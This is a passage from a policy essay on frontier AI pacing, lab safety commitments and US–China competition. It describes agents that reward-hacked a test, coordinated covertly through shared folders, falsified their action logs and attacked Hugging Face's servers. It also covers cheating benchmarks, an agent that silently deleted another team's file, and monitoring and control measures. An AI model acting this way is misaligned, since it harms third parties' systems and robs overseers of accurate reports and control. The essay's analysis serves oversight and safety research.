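Anthropic went further than either of these in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change.

The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

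The second reason was that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer. The third was that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security that could stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

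In the policy, Anthropic added conditions that apply if it goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger. It must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promised to try seriously to match any competitor that finds a much better safeguard at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

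In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred an open admission to quietly breaking them later. Both his preference and his complaint are fair. Anthropic replaced a promise that was supposed to stop it with conditions that require it to explain itself.

### China, or just competitors?

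None of these clauses mentions China. OpenAI's refers to "another frontier AI model developer", and Google's refers to relevant organizations and other publicly available models. Anthropic's policy does not mention China anywhere. Its closest reference is a recommendation that the most powerful models be safe from people backed by "top-tier states".

A company can have China in mind without naming it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that competition between the two countries was much of the reason for the higher security levels in Anthropic's original policy. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety standard also depends on every competitor with comparable models being demonstrably careful, so one secretive lab among them, Chinese or American, would be enough to cancel it.

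Still, most of the pressure in early 2026 probably came from other American labs. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, and its closest competitors for the best models were OpenAI and Google. As Amodei pointed out in the same interview, one law can bind every American lab at once, but no such law exists between America and China. If a lab loosens its safeguards because of an American rival, Congress could solve that problem without China's cooperation.

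### How much did R1 cause?

DeepSeek-R1 changed the Western debate less than its timing suggests. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's current safety law, that September. Trump announced Stargate, the giant data-center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, on January 21, 2025, almost a week before Nvidia's shares crashed. Britain had published a plan to speed up AI growth on January 13, and France had chosen the name of its summit in 2024.

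The idea behind the competitor clauses also predates R1. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI adopted much the same reasoning six months later. Google published its version so soon after R1 that the company had probably written most of it beforehand.

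R1 may have indirectly affected Anthropic's later decision by strengthening the politicians who put competitiveness first, but that would have taken many steps, each of which also had other causes. Its effect on the debate is much easier to see. People who warned that China would overtake a careful America could now point to a working app, where before January 2025 they had to rely on forecasts. OpenAI cited DeepSeek by name in its submission, and Amodei publicly stated his views on keeping ahead of China for the first time, although he said he had held them for years.

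## The case for making one's own models safe whatever rivals do

The competitor clauses allow a lab to relax some precautions when other labs take few. But a lab's own model can do damage unrelated to any rival, and that may be reason enough to be careful, whatever Chinese labs do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A lab can train its models carefully, study how they work inside, and hold back any that look unsafe without anyone else's agreement.

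The harm can also come before any rival catches up. A leading lab trains and tests its strongest models internally before release, when no other lab has an equivalent, so it is the first to run the risk of any dangerous new ability.

### An example with two developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the total risk is 19 percent. If the first developer halves its own risk to 5 percent, the chance of no disaster rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent, and the total risk falls to 14.5 percent. The first developer's 5-point cut therefore lowers the total risk by 4.5 points, even though the second developer changes nothing.

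More generally, if the rival's risk of causing a disaster is *b*, cutting one's own risk by *d* lowers the total by *d* × (1 − *b*), so a careless rival reduces the benefit only in proportion to its own risk. Even if that risk were 50 percent, the same halving would lower the total from 55 percent to 52.5 percent. The benefit nearly disappears only when the rival is almost certain to cause a disaster anyway.

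The benefit in this example depends on the two labs' risks being independent. If both labs use the same flawed training method, their models may fail in the same circumstances, and the rival would then cause a disaster in just the cases where the first lab's precautions would have helped. If two risks of 10 percent are perfectly correlated, the total risk is 10 percent, and halving one of them doesn't reduce it. Real labs' risks are partly correlated, since the labs use similar methods but make different choices about training, testing and containment. The example also doesn't apply if only the first lab to reach some capability matters.

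### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a lab losing control of its own models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

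On July 8, OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and others ran an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software through a shared package store called Artifactory. One agent with an impossible task used the store to ask for help by creating folders whose names contained messages. Other agents found the folders and replied.

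Impossible tasks led to much of what followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they obtained each flag, so they set out to fool the scorer. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Others learned to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

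The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, and a day later the agents were running commands on the company's servers. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to Redwood Research's edition of the report, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during that period quickly joined in, although they recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, then carried on when another posted "GO". A few refused. The effort was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag.

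METR's counts are estimates. Its investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marked. The main events are not in doubt, because OpenAI gives the same account and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

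The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one person's forecast, made while he was arguing for a policy. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last, in a personal post on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

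### What OpenAI could have done differently

OpenAI mostly blames its own choices for the agents' behavior, which was an elaborate case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. NIST, the American standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks carefully to prevent this. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more frequent, and OpenAI believes this began with training models to work in teams.

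OpenAI also had safeguards that it hadn't applied to these tests. In a later experiment, the research team found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also hadn't run its existing monitors, which read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

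These figures suggest that a lab's own practice matters a great deal. But OpenAI produced them itself, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. The same monitors might do worse against a new kind of attack. OpenAI had also missed simpler warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27.

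Afterwards, OpenAI took several measures that did not require a rival's cooperation. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed some of its training and began building more isolated test environments. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also changing its training rewards to encourage models to report broken tasks, stop safely and distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

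### How often different models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, providing some independent evidence on cheating. One of its tests covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

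| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

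The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese labs Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating. But the two worst models are American and closed. Cheating rates also vary a lot within a single company. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Better training is a likely reason, though the test cannot separate its effect from that of other differences between the models, such as size.

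Cheating on small tasks may also lead to worse behavior. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August showing that models that learned to cheat in training later behaved in more seriously misaligned ways.

Still, a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Chance could explain the order of the best few models, though not the far larger gap between the top and bottom of the table. The ranking also depends on the kind of test. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in ordinary material. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

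Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results of such tests. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that he was evaluating its ability to play chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 games. When he added a definition of "your own ability", it used the program in none of five games. Astra may have misunderstood the rules rather than ignored them. But clear rules don't always prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security firm Dreadnode, gave 22 models hacking tasks. Explicit threats and prohibitions cut cheating from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent overall, but four models cheated more.

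Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has also found that asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models it tested said their cheating was wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on the institute's hacking tests. These figures don't contradict Gray Swan's, because they cover older models and different tasks.

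The biggest gap concerns agents working in groups, as they did in the July attack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent followed, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A model with a rate of 0.8 percent in single runs might therefore behave much worse in a group. Tests on ordinary tasks also cannot show what a model would do with a real chance to escape human control, especially if it can tell it is being tested.

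### When a rival's model can do the same harm

A critic could accept all this and still object that one lab's safety work achieves little if a rival's model can do the same worldwide damage. For misuse, this is often true. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost an attacker to break the safeguards of four leading models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its subtitle is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If a terrorist can switch to the weakest model, the two developers' risks are no longer independent, and halving one might hardly change the total.

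The objection is much weaker for a model that acts on its own. OpenAI's agents would have been no less likely to attack Hugging Face if a Chinese lab had owned an equally dangerous model. The Chinese model would have added a second risk, which the two-developer example already includes, but OpenAI would still have reduced the first by being careful.

Safety work can also lower the risk from a rival's models, because other labs can easily copy published methods. If the second developer in the example copied enough to reduce its risk from 10 percent to 8, the combined risk would fall from 14.5 percent to 12.6. Amodei adds that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That is plausible for finding and fixing software flaws, but harder to rely on where attack is easier than defense.

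### Does safety work slow a lab down?

Some safety work certainly slows research. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" after the attack. Virtualization Review (2026) explains that OpenAI's 20 percent figure for monitoring refers to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and that it varies substantially between tasks. It does not mean that research as a whole goes 20 percent slower.

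Accidents also slow developers down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company has also had to notify more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might slow the United States little or not at all, and could even be faster overall.

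This is a good argument against extreme haste, but it doesn't prove that caution never puts a lab at a disadvantage. OpenAI lost part of that time because it chose to stop and fix the problem, and a more reckless lab might have carried on. Accidents slow such a lab down only if they ruin its own work or if customers, courts or governments penalize it.

Many alignment methods also make models more useful. Training on people's ratings of answers, which began partly as alignment research, helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. Training models not to cheat likewise makes them both safer and more useful to customers. When models had no warning against cheating in Kouremetis's tests, they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1 percent, and a company that pays for finished work wants the tasks honestly solved.

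Commercial pressure will not produce all the necessary safety work, however. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the market with very high rates of cheating. Customers will pay for models that work honestly, but they see little benefit from a tightly sealed test environment or from a model that the lab keeps to itself. Since a lab already has a business reason to make its models honest, its public commitments matter most for sealing test environments and for handling models it doesn't release.

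### Falling behind and losing influence

Even a modest loss of speed might do harm if it made a careful lab lose its influence. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on influence. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, so other labs adopt them to compete. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so.

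He offers no figures and has an obvious interest in believing it. He concedes that the method works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he maintains that the method still works to some extent for other companies. Public scores might help those companies compete on safety without having the most capable model. Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes Gray Swan's tracker will have this effect, InternetUA reports.

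The two-developer example gives some idea of how much influence a developer would have to lose to cancel out its safety gains. Suppose the first developer halves its risk to 5 percent but falls behind as a result, and its best engineers and customers move to the second. The second developer's risk would have to rise from 10 percent to about 14.7, or by nearly half, to bring the total back to 19 percent. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to cause such a rise, but dropping out of the frontier altogether might if the lab that took over was much more careless.

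## The cases for slowing within the American lead and for slowing only by agreement

A lab can make its own models safer without anyone's agreement, but each month of delay shrinks its lead over its rivals. Amodei proposes that American labs slow down together by less than their lead over China, while the US government limits Chinese labs' access to chips. Others who also take Chinese competition seriously think that no likely lead is long enough, and that the most powerful AI will be safe only if China slows down too.

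### What the extra time is for

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers have real misbehavior to study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

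Amodei's September essay sets out three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. In one, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators, such as one from METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He considers this the key step for verifying any promise to go slowly, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

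In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on standards and pace. Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law is the likely obstacle, since competitors who agree to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel.

The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In his November sequel, Amodei wants the United States to pursue this with China "while also holding the line on export controls". As he did after R1, he relies on chip controls to give America time for safety work. Anthropic had already urged policymakers to tighten them and to disrupt distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now backs three bills on the subject. He also summarizes Amodei's reply to people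 who raise China as an objection, which is that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he also writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is too short to provide two years, so either it has to grow or China has to slow down as well.

### A law for every American lab

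One law could at least make all the American labs slow down at once, and in November Amodei proposed five principles for it:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
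4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. Regulators pace the frontier itself. Amodei favors blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the most original of these. Labs have used AI for years in small ways to improve AI, such as filtering training data or speeding up calculations on their chips, and Amodei sees no reason to forbid that. He proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a regulator could lengthen. A lab that finished a model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not use it to improve future models until the period ended, though its older models could still help with research. This would give staff time to examine the new model before it helped build the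 next one.

He would also let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that he wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

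The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and recommends policy, welcomed much of this the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the first three principles outright and calls waiting periods promising, though he would make them longer. He disagrees with Amodei about how to pace the frontier. Amodei's thresholds require someone to judge whether a lab's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about that. He would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. A cap is cruder, because it slows careful and careless labs equally, but officials can measure computing power more easily than safety.

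### What labs did without waiting

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their own work, and neither waited for a law or for China.

| Developer | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and preparations for the next release |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Product launches |
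| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research and development |
| Anthropic, after each new frontier model | Use of that model to improve future models, for 14 days | Other uses of the model |

Part of OpenAI's August pause lasted longer than the official two weeks. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the company had resumed some of the work by August 19 but was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Altman said the delay would affect later releases but that new models would still arrive soon. The timing was commercially awkward because investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

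OpenAI paused frontier training again in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), says the pause began earlier and ran from September 20 to October 1. News that training had resumed came only in late October. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

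No accident prompted Anthropic to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and used the delay mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that the company would postpone the training further if needed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

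That is probably too generous. Readers of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Both could be right, since a lab can time a real sacrifice to coincide with a lull. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would matter more than the delay if Anthropic kept to it as AI progress sped up, because the rest of a lab's research can continue while one training run is paused. In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

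OpenAI faced the same suspicion. Liu quotes the worry that safety pauses could be used to explain away disappointing training runs, and that outsiders cannot easily tell such pauses from real caution. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, which makes this use of them less likely, but also makes them weaker evidence of how the company would act without an incident.

These episodes still count against the claim that no lab will slow down while China continues. But America lost very little of its lead in them because other American labs carried on, so they are poor evidence that a lab would give up six months or a year on its own. Neither company has offered to do that.

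### The White House Accord

In mid-September Trump dismissed calls for pacing, but on September 29 he signed a safety agreement with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence," his new name for AI.

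The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

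The accord covers some of what Amodei asked for. He sees it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators, and its regular meetings could produce the common standards in his second step. But it creates no legal duties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. An auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the third layer but would learn far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

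The Trump administration had already held models back that summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can evidently slow American labs when it sees a danger, but it acted with few published rules and restricted who could use finished models rather than how fast labs built new ones.

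### Could America slow both countries by itself?

*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that an American slowdown might slow Chinese labs too. The same people often claim both that China will overtake America if America slows down and that Chinese labs have advanced by copying American models. The second claim undermines the first, because labs that have stayed close behind by copying may not know how to advance without new American models to follow.

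How much of its lead America would lose by slowing depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that America leads by eight months and works at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If China works independently at full speed, it makes twelve months' worth, and the American lead falls to two months. Now suppose that two fifths of China's progress comes from copying, and that this part halves when American progress does. China then makes 9.6 months' worth, and America keeps a lead of 4.4 months. If American labs stopped the copying altogether and nothing replaced it, China would make only 7.2 months' worth, and the lead would be 6.8 months. That is why Amodei's plan combines pacing with chip controls and measures against distillation.

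The numbers depend on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured well. *America First* acknowledges that it relies on "a few interesting tweets" and calls its whole argument speculation. Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. The essay's best suggestion is to measure how much of each new Chinese model derives from public American ones before predicting what a slowdown would do.

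The author also imagines American labs slowing their public releases while continuing to advance internally at near full speed. This would preserve the lead and deprive Chinese labs of models to copy. But much of the danger would remain, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, and labs would use their strongest models to build successors whether or not the public could buy them.

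### The case for slowing only together

Anthropic openly asked on June 4 for a system that would let labs worldwide pause together, which no other frontier lab had done before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. In effect, Anthropic was offering to slow down if others verifiably did the same.

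Eight weeks later, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a similar position in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan names Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

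The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later, rather than a pause now. Axios reports that the signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone, and that some went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required coordination.

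Labs face the same prisoner's dilemma as countries. A reliable way to check on everyone changes this, because each lab can promise to slow down for as long as the others do, and none has to go first on trust alone.

A company can also use this argument as an excuse, since it is easy to promise to slow down if everyone else does. A fair test is whether the company does what doesn't depend on others, such as letting outsiders check its work. Anthropic passed this test on outside evaluators in September, and both it and OpenAI have now slowed down a little on their own, although their employees had described doing so as nearly impossible. OpenAI has also looked for partners. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, although getting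 competitors to agree might be difficult.

### How many years does safety need?

Lifland thinks that slowing down within the American lead would fail because the lead provides only months, while making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people, even if AI does much of the safety research. He therefore concludes that China probably has to take part in the slowdown.

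The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain some time and show Beijing that Washington is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down.

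Amodei writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes labs can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Yet Lifland's fallback is very close to Amodei's main plan. Both would have America go as slowly as its lead allows and hold China back in the meantime. They differ on whether to try a full pause first, and the right choice depends largely on how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, a longer lead and a moderate slowdown might provide enough time. If it takes ten years, chip controls will not create a lead that long, and Amodei's plan would only postpone the danger.

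Neither man can show that his estimate is right. Amodei's plan has a serious gap because he is vague about what labs must learn in the extra year or two before it becomes safe to speed up again. Lifland's plan would use up part of the lead by pausing before the talks begin, so if the talks lasted nine months and then collapsed, America might have no lead left within which to go slowly. America would need to set a time limit in advance, which would give Beijing some reason to wait for the limit to pass.

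### What would make China agree?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein focus more on Beijing's incentives. They argue that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A deal in which both countries slow down equally would do that, because whichever country was ahead at the start would stay ahead. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to win a mutual deal.

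If China expects to catch up without an agreement, it has good reason to refuse one that preserves the American lead. A credible threat to throttle Chinese AI, most obviously by cutting off chips, makes refusal less attractive because China would fall further behind without a deal. The trade in the essay's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", works only if Washington will actually give up throttling when Beijing agrees to pacing.

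This is awkward for Amodei, who wants both to negotiate with China and to keep export controls. If the controls stay in place whatever Beijing does, they give it no reason to agree. If Washington lifts them in return for an agreement, it gives up the main thing that keeps China behind, and it would need great confidence that China was complying. A partial exchange might work better, with America allowing China more chips as inspectors confirmed each stage of its compliance.

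Salib and Lifland would also send Beijing different messages. A country that pauses first shows that it cares about the danger by accepting a real disadvantage, whereas one that threatens first may convince its rival that talk of safety is a cover for staying ahead. But a pause without any pressure lets China benefit from the lower risk and catch up without conceding anything. America could combine the two approaches by pausing for a fixed period and announcing what it would do to Chinese access to chips if no agreement followed. The American government has yet to choose either. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the president had turned down cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

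### Stopping without an agreement

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that labs should not wait for any of this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day waiting period far too short. He imagines that, once AI starts to improve itself, Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before losing control of them. Six waits of 14 days would delay the catastrophe by only 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who proposes slowing to 50. After the November essay, he wrote that it would have been fairer to say slowing to 85.

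Häggström's calculation measures only how long the waits postpone a disaster, which he assumes will follow. If staff found and fixed a serious flaw during one of the 14-day waits, they could prevent the disaster. But two weeks is a short time to find one. METR and Redwood's investigators needed six days just for their work at OpenAI on a single incident that the company had already identified. Häggström's other complaint is harder to answer. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days is a sensible minimum for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself.

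Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. His view favors a debated strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Dearnaley argues against it with a hypothetical example. Suppose that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful lab leads, but only 60 percent if that lab drops out and others build it. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

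That leaves out the possibility that a leading lab could shock governments into stopping everyone by shutting down its research and explaining why. Suppose a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57 percent chance of causing that slowdown. That seems too much to expect while the president calls the danger a hoax and Chinese labs are less than a year behind. A chance that high might be reasonable to expect with a sympathetic government and a rival that had already offered to join. The numbers also depend on the careful lab being much safer than its competitors, which the lab itself is badly placed to judge.

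### What verification would have to show

Almost everyone in this dispute, except those who favor stopping unilaterally, relies on verification. What an inspector needs to see depends on what the labs have promised.

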